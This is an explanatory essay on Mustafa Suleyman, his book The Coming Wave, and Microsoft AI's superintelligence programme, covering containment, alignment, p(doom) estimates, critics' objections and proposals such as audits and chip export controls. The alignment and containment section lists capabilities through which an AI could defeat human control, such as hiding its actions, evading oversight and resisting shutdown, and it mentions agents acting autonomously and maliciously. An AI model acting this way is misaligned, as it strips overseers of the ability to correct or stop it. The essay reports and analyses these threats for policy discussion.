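# Mustafa Suleyman on containing AI and on the probability of doom

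## Who is Mustafa Suleyman, and what do containment, alignment and "p(doom)" mean?

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who runs Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own AI models. He co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Since November 2025 he has led Microsoft's attempt to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays subordinate to people. He is also a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, and his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) is about whether societies can keep powerful new technologies under control.

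### From DeepMind to Microsoft

Suleyman, who turned 42 in August 2026, grew up in north London, the son of a Syrian taxi driver and an English nurse. He began a degree in philosophy and theology at Oxford but left at 19. Early in his career, he helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, advised Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London, on human rights, and started a consultancy that applied conflict-resolution methods to social problems.

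In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, the older brother of his best friend. After Google bought DeepMind, he became the laboratory's head of applied AI, responsible for finding uses for its research. In 2016 one resulting system recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres and cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. He also launched DeepMind Health, which built tools for the National Health Service, and set up a research unit on ethics and society, so his interest in governing the technology began well before the book.

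In August 2019 DeepMind placed Suleyman on administrative leave after employees accused him of bullying, and the company hired an outside lawyer to investigate. Its leaders told staff by email that his management style "fell short" of what they expected. Suleyman later apologised. That December he announced a move from DeepMind to a policy post at Google, which he left in January 2022. Two months later he co-founded Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, and Karén Simonyan, a researcher on DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. Inflection made Pi, a chatbot for conversation and emotional support. In September 2023, while at Inflection, Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar.

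Six months later he joined Microsoft. In a memo of 19 March 2024, published by Microsoft (2024), chief executive Satya Nadella told employees that Suleyman and Simonyan would form a new organisation called Microsoft AI. Suleyman became its chief executive and took charge of the teams behind the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Several Inflection staff joined too. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience*, a profile produced with a commercial partner, puts the deal at $650 million and describes it as effectively absorbing Inflection.

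Suleyman's job at that point was consumer products. Nadella wrote that Microsoft would keep building on the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Microsoft's most important AI partner. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can do), although the company did develop smaller language models and systems for images and voice. The two companies renegotiated, and on 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. He told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced leading-edge models.

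On 17 March 2026, Microsoft posted a memo each from Nadella and Suleyman under the title *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Nadella merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot into one organisation under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had been working for Suleyman. Andreou now reports to Nadella and has only an informal reporting line to Suleyman. Suleyman stayed chief executive of Microsoft AI but turned to models, which he promised to deliver "over the next 5 years". In his memo, Nadella asked for models that get better test results, cost less to run, bring research breakthroughs and fit business customers' needs more closely.

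Suleyman begins the argument in his memo by saying that he came to Microsoft with "an overriding mission" to create superintelligence. He may well have seen it that way, but Nadella mentioned no such mission in the 2024 memo, and the OpenAI contract would have stood in its way.

His role in relation to the team has since become less clear. In August 2026, Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) described Ali Farhadi as the leader of the Superintelligence team, which suggests that Suleyman now oversees it from a level above. He remains the public face of the work. In early November 2026, the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) still called him Microsoft AI's chief executive, in a report on his quarrel with the rival laboratory Anthropic over whether AI models might be conscious and deserve welfare.

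### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, defines AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as the point at which it goes far beyond that. Journalists use the terms more loosely. The L.A. Times calls superintelligence a hypothetical system that is better than the best humans at all tasks, while Axios uses both terms for AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence across a broad set of disciplines. A system slightly better than the best humans at every task would be superintelligent by the L.A. Times definition but not by Suleyman's. His own programme complicates matters further, because he wants systems that far exceed people within particular fields, and such a system need not be an AGI.

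Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is one route by which AI might get from the first stage to the second. Engineers use a model to help design and train its successor, which is better at the work and so is given a larger share of the next round, and so on. If each round also goes faster than the last, the engineers have less time to examine each model before it starts work on its replacement. This is why Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the process among the feared routes to catastrophe. But Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that future gains in performance would come from recursive self-improvement and that Microsoft was pursuing it too, "and we should".

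### Alignment and containment

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour consistent with human interests. Containment of a single system means having enforceable limits on what it can do and reach, and being able to shut it down. People often confuse the two.

Suppose a restaurant owner hands her ordering to an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions. She wants good ingredients at a fair price, but the developers trained the agent only to lower the bill, so it buys fish that is a day from going off. The agent is misaligned, but it is also contained. It can spend no more than £300 a day, it can order from only five suppliers, it has no access to the bank account, and the owner can switch it off from her phone, so the worst she will suffer is some bad fish.

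Her neighbour has an agent whose aims match his own exactly, but he has given it the password to the bank account, set no spending limit and kept no way to turn it off. On most days his kitchen runs better than hers. Then a fraudster writes to say that the butcher has changed banks, and the agent, trying to help the restaurant, pays a month's takings to the wrong account. The agent was aligned but not contained, so the owner had no way to stop the payment.

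Either property can limit the damage when the other fails. Microsoft AI calls for both. *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) describes humanist superintelligence as AI that remains "controllable, aligned" and in the service of humanity. The two properties are not fully independent, however. The spending limit in the first restaurant holds because the agent cannot get round it. Axios lists the abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could threaten human control: planning independently over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Axios cites, found that today's systems fall short of that, though Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. A misaligned system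 that did have those abilities could defeat limits that would hold a weaker one, so relying on containment and leaving alignment for later becomes less safe as systems become more capable.

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman mainly uses the word in a second, wider sense. There, containment means limiting and controlling whole technologies across society, above all AI and synthetic biology, and shutting them down if necessary. His "containment problem" is the tendency of useful technologies to spread beyond anyone's control. Microsoft could perfectly control all its own models and still do nothing to contain a rival's model or one that anyone can download.

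### What a p(doom) measures

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

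The probability is subjective, meaning that it measures how strongly someone believes that something will happen. A weather forecaster's 30 per cent chance of rain is also partly a judgement, but anyone can check whether it rained on about three in ten of the days for which she gave that figure. Estimates of the chance of human extinction can't be checked this way. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is between 10 and 20 per cent, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "really just making a wild guess". Axios quotes his remark alongside widely varying estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has said 99.99 per cent, and Elon Musk has said about 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

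The estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI, and perhaps partly because they are answering different questions. Axios gives no time limit for any of these figures and notes that "doom" means extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both say in a survey that their p(doom) is 10 per cent. Their answers are recorded as agreeing, but Ruth means a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone before 2040, while Daniel means a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of society to AI, or worse, at any time in the future. Daniel thinks that one in five of his bad futures ends in extinction, which puts his probability of extinction at 2 per cent. He also thinks that only a tenth of that risk falls before 2040, so his answer to Ruth's question would be 0.2 per cent, a fiftieth of hers. Ruth's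 answer to Daniel's question would be at least 10 per cent, and probably well above it, because it would also include later and milder disasters.

A p(doom) figure is also ambiguous about what the respondent assumes people will do. Someone might sincerely estimate 20 per cent if governments and companies carry on as they are, and 5 per cent if they manage to put strict controls on AI. Which number she gives as her p(doom) depends on how far she expects containment to succeed.

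### The puzzle, and the documents

Suleyman calls containment the urgent challenge of the century, yet he dismisses attempts to estimate the danger that makes it urgent. His remarks at the launch of the superintelligence team show a similar tension. He told Axios that he and his colleagues were not doomers but "accelerationists" who want science and technology to go as fast as possible, subject to some constraints. In the same week he told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He can consistently call for containment and dismiss the estimates, since people take precautions against many things whose odds they could not state. But ranking one danger above the century's others seems to require at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. Either Suleyman has such an idea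 and prefers not to put a number on it, or he thinks the case for containment doesn't need one.

The evidence for what he thinks, and for what Microsoft has promised, lies mainly in these documents:

- September 2023: *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar.
- 6 November 2025: *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman's essay on the programme, and the shorter statement that announced the team.
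- December 2025: the interview on Bloomberg's *The Mishal Husain Show* in which Suleyman pledged that Microsoft would not go on developing a system that could escape human control.
- 17 March 2026: the two memos on the reorganisation.
- 14 September 2026: the draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Microsoft AI published for consultation. It runs to 37 pages, and Microsoft means it to guide the development of its own models from 2027, as Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports. Suleyman gave an interview on the same day to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, calling on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety.

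## Why does "The Coming Wave" say that technology must be contained?

Suleyman's case for containment starts from history. He thinks that useful technologies have nearly always spread beyond the control of the people who made them, and that AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones) will do the same, with much worse results. *The Coming Wave* is in the first person despite its two authors, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

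1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread. People have rarely managed to stop one.
2. Once a technology has spread, its inventors can't control what others do with it, and a more powerful technology can do more harm.
3. AI and synthetic biology are exceptionally powerful, and they have four features that make them harder to contain than earlier technologies.
4. Governments, companies and researchers have strong reasons to develop them, and most will carry on even if a few hold back.
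5. AI and synthetic biology will therefore spread, and if nobody controls them, someone will eventually cause a catastrophe.
6. Controlling them through mass surveillance would create a dystopia, and giving them up would leave societies stagnant.
7. So societies must find a way to contain them that avoids catastrophe, dystopia and stagnation.

Claims 1 to 4 explain why the first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and claims 5 and 6 explain why a later chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible".

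### What counts as containment

Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an extract from the book's third chapter, treats containment as a society's ability to limit a technology or shut it down at every stage, from early research to everyday use. Sometimes this means stopping a technology from spreading in the first place, but a society can also contain a technology that it uses widely. For example, a city that lets cars into its centre has contained them in this sense if it could close the streets next week should the air get bad enough, but not if its shops, hospitals and commuters depend so much on driving that it can't.

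Societies tend to lose control of their technologies. In the glossary of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar give two reasons for this containment problem: technologies spread widely, and they have effects that nobody can predict or control. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people just wanted to play music. Early car enthusiasts praised the engine for ridding city streets of horse dung and had no idea of global warming. Suleyman calls the worst surprises "revenge effects", in which a technology defeats its own purpose, as when doctors and farmers overuse antibiotics and make them less effective. He says containment matters more as technologies become more powerful, because people build more of their lives around them.

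The book uses two standards of containment, and how hard the problem is depends on which one applies. Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, a consultancy's selection of sentences from the book, includes a passage in which containment mostly means "meaningful control": being able to stop a particular use, redirect research or keep a technology away from dangerous people. Governments already have a good deal of that control over medicines and airliners. But Suleyman says past successes, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, are not "containment proper", because none of them stopped a whole wave of general-purpose technology. By that standard, nobody has ever contained one. He applies this stricter standard to the past but uses the looser one when he describes what societies should now aim for.

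### Do useful technologies always spread?

A general-purpose technology, such as farming, writing or electricity, makes many other inventions possible. Suleyman cites a study that counted 24 of them in human history, and they have been arriving faster. Seven emerged in the ten thousand years before 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years.

Technologies spread, Suleyman says, because demand leads makers to improve them, which lowers their price and raises demand further. Carl Benz patented his car in 1886 but had sold only 69 by 1893 and 1,709 by 1900. Cars became common after 1908 with Henry Ford's Model T, which was cheap because he built it on a moving assembly line. The world now has about 2 billion combustion engines, in everything from lawnmowers to container ships. The price of light fell even further. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that the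 labour that bought 54 minutes of good light in the eighteenth century now buys more than 50 years of it.

Suleyman and Bhaskar call this pattern a "seemingly immutable law". In their account, the people who resisted it lost. Workers who feared for their livelihoods smashed machines, but the machines came anyway. The Ottoman Empire tried to restrict printing in Arabic script and eventually gave up. Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed the book for Air University, thinks such examples undermine Suleyman's appeal, because he asks people to rally behind containment after showing that it fails.

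Nuclear weapons are the partial exception. The nuclear powers deliberately kept most other countries from getting them, and it helped that the weapons are very expensive and complicated to make. It also helped, though Suleyman emphasizes this less, that hardly anyone outside a government has a use for one, which makes a ban much easier to keep than a ban on cars would be. The Montreal Protocol had a similar advantage, because shoppers didn't care which chemical kept their food cold, so manufacturers could switch.

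*AI's Wave*, a 2024 review by Mitcham and Fuchs, questions the historical claim itself, saying that professional historians of technology would criticise the wave metaphor as simplistic. The review doesn't explain why, but the glossary of *The Coming Wave* suggests one reason. It defines a wave as the global spread of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose one. If a technology has to spread before it counts as a wave, the claim that waves spread is close to true by definition. To test whether technologies usually spread, a historian would have to list the inventions that looked promising in their day, including those that people rejected or abandoned, and count how many spread. The book's list of 24 can't be used for this test because it includes only technologies that spread.

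The Ottoman case is also weaker than it looks. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the first Arabic-script book printed with movable type in any Arabic-speaking country to 1706, in Aleppo, and Ibrahim Müteferrika's printing project in the Ottoman capital to two decades later. Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s, so the delay lasted about 250 years, however much official restrictions contributed to it. Most people would consider it a great success if governments kept the recipe for a deadly virus out of circulation for that long. But printing flourished elsewhere in Europe throughout the delay, so the example does support the narrower claim that one state's refusal doesn't stop a technology from spreading through others. That is still a serious problem with engineered viruses, because a pandemic would spread to the states that had refused the technology.

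Brian Merchant rejects the usual lesson drawn from the Luddites, that slowing technological change is impossible and somehow wrong. According to CPA Canada's *Rage against the machine*, a review of his history *Blood in the Machine*, the Luddites hated the factories, which took them from their homes and turned skilled artisans into "hands", more than they hated the machines. If Merchant is right, they were fighting over who would control the machines and on what terms, which is close to what Suleyman means by meaningful control. Their defeat would then be evidence about the balance of power between workers and factory owners in their day, more than about the nature of technology.

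Suleyman's best reply is that he needs only the claim that AI and synthetic biology will spread, not a universal law. He can support that claim by pointing to the features of these technologies and to who wants them. The historical record then gives him a reason to expect trouble, and his conclusion depends more on the rest of the argument.

### The four features of the new wave

Nuclear weapons again make a useful comparison, because they lack nearly all of the features that worry Suleyman about AI and synthetic biology.

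Asymmetry means that a small group can have effects far out of proportion to its size. Building an atomic bomb took a state, but survival8 (2026), a blog that summarises the book by chapter, describes how small teams with hobby drones and improvised explosives slowed and disrupted a 40-kilometre Russian armoured column advancing on Kyiv early in the invasion of Ukraine. The small side was defending itself in that example, whereas Suleyman is mostly afraid of attackers. According to a reader's notes on the book, *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, he thinks the new technologies shift power from defence to offence, since a single engineered pathogen could start a pandemic. His disaster scenarios require both that small groups gain on large ones and that attackers gain on defenders, and the first can happen without the second.

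Hyper-evolution is Suleyman's term for very fast improvement. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022. The computation used to train the best AI models grew about a billionfold in less than ten years. Warheads can stay much the same during a decade of treaty negotiations, but an AI law that took as long to write would regulate models that nobody used any more.

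An omni-use technology has a huge range of uses, good and bad. In a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, Suleyman says that containing one is "always going to be much harder" than containing a single-task technology in a small niche. That is because outlawing AI would take away translation, medical research and whatever else people had come to use it for, whereas outlawing a nerve gas deprives the public of almost nothing. A regulator who wants to keep the good uses has to separate them from the bad ones, even though the same model and skills often serve both.

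The last feature is autonomy. Older technologies needed human operators, so governments could control the technology by controlling the operators, as they do with pilots. Suleyman thinks this is becoming less true of AI, which can find methods its makers didn't foresee. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, found strategies that the best players had missed for thousands of years. He says the new technologies are autonomous only "in some respects", and people are to blame for most of the disasters in the book. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the primary threat to the nation-state is "the proliferation of power". The podcast's hosts summarise his view as that AI pursuing its own agenda would become a real concern only in eight to twelve years.

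### Why people will build it anyway

Suleyman gives five reasons why this technology, which is already hard to contain, won't stay in the laboratory. Governments fear falling behind their rivals, and companies expect enormous profits. Researchers publish their work openly, so a discovery in one laboratory soon reaches the rest. Inventors want the glory of being first. People also need what the technology could provide, such as better medicines, clean energy and enough food in a changing climate.

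For the same reasons, Suleyman thinks one company's restraint would achieve little. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked whether Inflection, which was then building one of the world's largest supercomputers, was speeding up the race that Suleyman had warned about in the book. Suleyman answered that "the entire ecosystem of creation defaults to production", and that the models would be just as likely to appear if he stayed out. One listener commented that only a small handful of companies were racing, and that a chief executive who wanted to minimise the risk would at least try to arrange a joint slowdown before declaring the cause hopeless. Suleyman's answer doesn't rule out a joint slowdown, because it only addresses what he could achieve alone.

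In their review of *The Coming Wave* for *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), both with the US Army, call Suleyman "spot on" about the containment problem but reject his remark that the logic of nation-states is "utterly inevitable". They argue that rivalry follows from a choice to see the world as a contest between sovereign states, and that states could choose détente and cooperation instead. They conclude that containment has to be international and that states would have to give up some power to achieve it.

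They are right that rivalry is a choice, but no state can make the choice alone. Suppose two countries would both be safer if neither built a dangerous system, but each would be much worse off if only its rival had one. Each will build it unless it can be confident that the other won't, and that confidence requires inspections and penalties that both accept. Rivals have managed this before, for example with nuclear weapons. So the incentives make containment difficult, especially to start, but not impossible.

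### A pandemic from a garage

Suleyman's most detailed scenario in the opening chapter comes from a seminar he attended shortly before Covid-19. A professor with more than twenty years' experience showed that the price of DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA to order, was falling. One cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and would fit on a bench in a garage, and anyone with graduate training in biology, or enough enthusiasm for learning online, could use it. The professor said that someone could soon make pathogens that were deadlier and more contagious than anything in nature, and that these might spread without symptoms or resist treatment. The professor added that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people".

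The scenario shows why Suleyman treats AI and synthetic biology as one wave, even though the seminar wasn't about AI. With the machine, a person doesn't need an expensive laboratory, and with an AI system that coaches its user, they need less expertise. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the law should forbid models that make it easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

The risk in this scenario depends on how many people could carry it out, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 10,000 people have the skill and equipment to make such a pathogen, that one in 10,000 of them tries each year, and that one attempt in 100 works. That would cause one such pandemic every hundred years on average. If cheaper machines and AI tutors raised the number of capable people to a million, and the other two rates stayed the same, there would be one every year on average. This is why falling prices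 can frighten Suleyman even if people become no more malicious.

Critics can dispute the success rate in this sum. Suleyman reports that the audience objected that there must be effective controls, that such diseases must be difficult to create, and that someone could lock down the databases and secure the hardware. He treats these objections as "griping and hedging", but they are reasons to think the rate is low. If only one attempt in 10 million works, then by the same sum a million capable people would produce one such pandemic every 100,000 years. The falling price of synthesisers is good evidence that more people can buy the equipment, but little evidence of how many of them could turn a strand of DNA into a working virus, grow enough of it, release it and get past the public health response. Suleyman would need evidence on those later steps to settle the matter, and in this chapter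 he offers only the professor's word.

### The dilemma

A government that believed the professor could respond in two obvious ways. It could watch everyone who might make a pathogen, which would eventually mean watching nearly everyone as machines and know-how spread. Officials would need to know who buys the equipment, what they read and whom they talk to, and they could use the same records against journalists and political opponents. Suleyman expects some countries to do this, and he thinks it would end in a dystopia. Or the government could ban the technology. He doubts many would, because its commercial and strategic value is too great, and he thinks a ban would be dangerous even if it worked, because "technologically stagnant societies are historically unstable and prone to collapse". If governments do nothing, the technology spreads until somebody causes a catastrophe.

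The book calls this the dilemma. Suleyman's way out is a "narrow path" between openness and control, which he says gets narrower as the technology becomes cheaper and more powerful. He is inconsistent about how likely disaster is. In the glossary, he calls the dilemma a "growing likelihood" that technology, or its absence, "might" lead to disaster, but in the chapter itself he says that a powerful generation of technology leads humanity to catastrophe or dystopia "sooner or later". Taken literally, the second claim rules out a narrow path.

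The warning about stagnation seems to me the weakest of the three. It might be a good reason not to stop technology in general, but very few people want to do that. Governments have banned chemical and biological weapons without causing stagnation, and they could ban the sale of certain DNA sequences, or of one type of AI system, and leave everything else alone. Suleyman's strongest argument against a narrow ban is that AI is so general that it is hard to decide what the ban should cover.

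Worley instead objects that the book dwells on worst cases and overlooks how societies might adapt gradually. Gradual adaptation has worked for cars and aircraft, whose makers and regulators learned from thousands of accidents. It works less well when the first serious accident could kill millions, so how far it helps depends on whether small incidents in AI and synthetic biology provide warning before large disasters.

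Scott Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale who reviewed the book for the *Guardian*, disputes its account of AI's benefits. He says that containing carbon, not AI, is the defining challenge of the age, and that Suleyman is "conveniently optimistic" that AI will solve it. If AI can solve the climate problem, Shapiro asks, why can't it solve the containment problem too?

It's a good joke, but climate change and containment are different kinds of problem. If an AI system helps engineers design a cheaper solar panel, people will buy the panel, and that helps with climate change even if no government signs anything. Useful things tend to spread, which helps in this case but makes containment harder. Containment mostly lacks agreement and enforcement among people with reasons to cheat, and a clever plan from a chatbot wouldn't remove those reasons. Shapiro does have a point about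 consistency, though. Suleyman is confident about what AI will do for the climate and gloomy about what people will do with AI, and he should explain why his confidence doesn't extend to both.

### The pessimism-aversion trap

Suleyman says that after the seminar everyone went out for dinner, ate pizza and told jokes, and that he joined in. He had seen something similar years before, when he told a dozen influential technology founders and executives that AI might destroy jobs and privacy. His last slide showed the townspeople from *The Simpsons* marching with clubs and torches. The audience was unmoved, and somebody asked why economic indicators showed no sign of what he was describing.

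These experiences led him to describe a "pessimism-aversion trap", in which people overwhelmed by fear of a dark possibility look away and analyse it badly. He thinks it is most common among people in secure and powerful positions, and that many of them agree with criticisms of technology but do nothing. He says he used to fall into it himself. He also includes people who say that sensible regulation will deal with the problem, as it did with cars, planes and medicines. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling this argument "the classic pessimism-averse answer".

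The trap is probably real. Most people have put off opening a letter because they expected bad news. The trap explains why someone might reject a true warning, but people also reject warnings because they are false. The founder who asked about economic indicators may have been afraid, or may have been asking for evidence. If Suleyman can attribute any objection to fear, no objection can count against him. He seems to see this problem, because he invites refutation and says that there is nothing he wants more than to be proven wrong. He also admits that he is "biased when it comes to the question of whether this matters", as you would expect of someone who builds AI for a living. Founders have reasons to exaggerate the importance of their products as well as to play down the dangers.

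Mitcham and Fuchs find Suleyman's account of the danger compelling but think he overstates the chances of averting it. They find something "deeply naive" in many of his proposals for containment, which include an Apollo programme for AI safety and new international treaties, and ask whether he is practising the pessimism aversion that he warns others about. Worley, in another review, thinks the book is alarmist.

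### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

At the end of the first chapter, Suleyman concedes that containment looks impossible but insists that "for all our sakes" it must be possible. This has at least three possible readings.

If it is an argument, it's a bad one, because even if a world without containment would be terrible, that is no evidence that containment is possible. By the same reasoning, every fatal disease would have a treatment.

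The "must" might be a moral demand that people do all they can to contain the technology. Nobody can have a duty to do what is truly impossible. The chapter title states that containment is impossible, but in the text Suleyman writes only that it "appears" impossible, and he asks whether there is "even a slim chance". A slim chance is enough for a duty to try, as it is for lifeboat crews who go out in weather in which they will probably find nobody alive.

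Suleyman's claim that containment must be possible might instead be a hope. A LessWrong review of the book, also titled *The Coming Wave*, highlights his statement that there is "compelling evidence that containment is not possible" but that "temperamentally I remain an optimist". By saying "temperamentally", he concedes that his optimism comes from his character and that the evidence points the other way. In a generally admiring review for BookBrowse, also titled *The Coming Wave*, Kurkowski (2023) says that his repeated insistence that containment must be possible leaves the reader "less than sanguine".

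I think "must" is best read as a demand, and the book's two standards of containment make that demand more reasonable than it sounds. Stopping the whole wave looks impossible, but meaningful control over the most dangerous uses must be possible, and governments have achieved that for some earlier technologies. On this reading, the two chapter titles no longer contradict each other, but the first becomes much less startling, since few people ever thought that anyone could stop AI altogether.

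The demand also assumes that trying to contain the technology won't make things worse. The lifeboat crew risk mainly their own lives, but a government that tries to contain synthetic biology may build the surveillance state that Suleyman fears and still fail to prevent the pandemic. So whether "we must try" depends on the kind of containment, how likely it is to work and what it would do to the people who live under it, as well as on the size of the danger. Suleyman takes this up in the book's last chapters, with ten steps that run from technical safety measures to international treaties.

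### Does the book say how likely any of this is?

In the opening chapter Suleyman lists AI-enabled cyberattacks, automated wars, engineered pandemics and a world subject to "unexplainable and yet seemingly omnipotent forces". He says the likelihood of each "may be small", but the consequences are huge and even a slim chance "requires urgent attention". Bhaskar and Suleyman repeat the point almost word for word in their summary for the Next Big Idea Club, also called *The Coming Wave*. Neither text gives a probability for any of the scenarios, and none of the reviewers discussed here quotes one from elsewhere in the book. The LessWrong reviewer finds Suleyman "mostly vague" even about what failure would look like, though he at one point mentions "an existential risk to the species".

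He also says he fears that an uncontained future is "increasingly likely". This is consistent with each disaster on his list being unlikely, if there are enough disasters and enough time. Ten independent dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any decade, give about a 40 per cent chance that at least one happens within fifty years. If each had a one in 10,000 chance per decade, the total would be about half of 1 per cent. Both 1 per cent and one in 10,000 could be called "small", so people who agreed with the whole chapter could still disagree about whether catastrophe was nearly an even bet or a remote possibility.

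Suleyman predicts when technology will be able to do certain things, but he doesn't estimate how likely people are to use it in particular ways. He says that AI looks set to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years of the book's writing. He thinks that an AI system will be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million on Amazon within three to five years, probably without human help, and he calls cheap, dexterous robots that take instructions in plain English "utterly inevitable" within twenty years. There may be a good reason why he gives dates but not probabilities, since there is a past trend to extrapolate for computing but not for engineered pandemics. He says that the professor's audience had heard "hard facts and cold probabilities", but he doesn't give the probabilities.

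## How does the book propose to contain it, and would the plan work?

*The Coming Wave* closes with ten steps towards containment. Suleyman and Bhaskar arrange them in concentric circles, with engineers in the laboratory at the centre and companies, governments, treaties and public opinion further out. They say that no step is enough by itself. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) compared the plan with the American diplomat George Kennan's policy of keeping the Soviet Union behind its borders through hard power and economic and cultural pressure. He would seal off rogue AI malware or an engineered pathogen, but he doesn't propose to do the same to AI as a whole.

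### Technical safety and audits

The innermost circle is research into making AI and synthetic biology safe, and Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for it. Governments would pay for much of the work, and the law would require companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. Engineers would keep dangerous systems physically separate and, above all, try to build an off switch that always works. In the passages that Principus reproduces, Suleyman admits that how to build one is "an open question" for technologies that run in many places at once and might resist being switched off.

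Mitcham and Fuchs think the comparison with Apollo is naive. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. Apollo had one customer and one destination, and everybody could see when the astronauts had landed. Nobody has agreed what would count as finishing the work of making AI safe, and Suleyman himself says that developers must solve alignment again each time anyone builds a sufficiently powerful system. So even a successful programme would produce only methods, and somebody would still have to get every developer to use them. That is a good reason to doubt that research will be enough, but not a reason to do less of it. Suleyman has called for ten times as many people to work on misalignment, and money can pay for that.

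Audits are meant to show whether the safety measures work. Outsiders would attack a system to find its weaknesses, companies that sell access to their models would check who their customers are, as banks do, and suppliers would screen every order for synthetic DNA. Suleyman was more specific in his 80,000 Hours interview, when Wiblin asked him which of the promises AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 should become law. Besides the ban on helping amateurs make weapons, he wanted "scale audits", which would require companies to disclose how big their latest models were. He also wanted to keep chatbots out of elections altogether, so that nobody could ask one whom to vote for, though he accepted that voters would lose some useful information.

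A scale audit measures size, which is only a rough guide to danger. In the same interview, Suleyman pointed out that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2020, and that three years later models with 1.5 or 2 billion had similar abilities. A parameter limit set in 2020 to catch GPT-3 would have missed these smaller models. Suleyman added that the total computation needed for training had not fallen nearly as much, so an inspector should measure that instead.

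He was also unsure who should do the auditing. Doctoral students might learn a company's secrets and then join a competitor. He preferred the security consultants companies already hire to break into their computers, because they have clearances and a commercial reason to keep quiet, but can still announce whether a client meets a standard. He didn't say who would pay them. If the AI companies did, an auditor who found that a client didn't meet the standard would risk losing the contract.

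### Choke points: the case of advanced chips

Audits and safety research take years, and the book's next step is meant to gain that time by slowing development. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and six companies dominate industrial-scale cloud computing, so a government that can restrict one of these suppliers can slow everyone who depends on it. On 7 October 2022 the United States did this to China by restricting exports of advanced chips.

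Suleyman also wanted to use chips as leverage. He said the US should require every buyer of Nvidia chips to agree to at least the White House promises (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption*). Unlike export controls, this would bind American companies as well as foreign ones.

The export controls at first raised Chinese developers' costs without stopping them from training the same models. Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a version of its H100 chip that it had cut down to stay within the limits. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that this probably slowed Chinese developers by 30 to 50 per cent, but that they could link the chips together and buy 50 per cent more of them. For example, if a training run takes 100 days on H100s and 150 days on the same number of H800s, it takes 100 days on 50 per cent more H800s. Suleyman expected the controls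 to have a much greater effect with the next generation of chips, which the US would refuse to sell to China at all.

How long a chip shortage would delay a developer depends on how fast the leaders are moving as well as on how strict the controls are. The computation used for the best models grew about a billionfold in a decade, or roughly eightfold a year. At that pace, a developer with two thirds of the leader's computing power is about ten weeks behind, and one with a tenth is about thirteen months behind. If the leaders' growth slowed to threefold a year, the developer with a tenth would be about two years behind. These estimates are based only on computing power, and a better training method can make up for missing chips.

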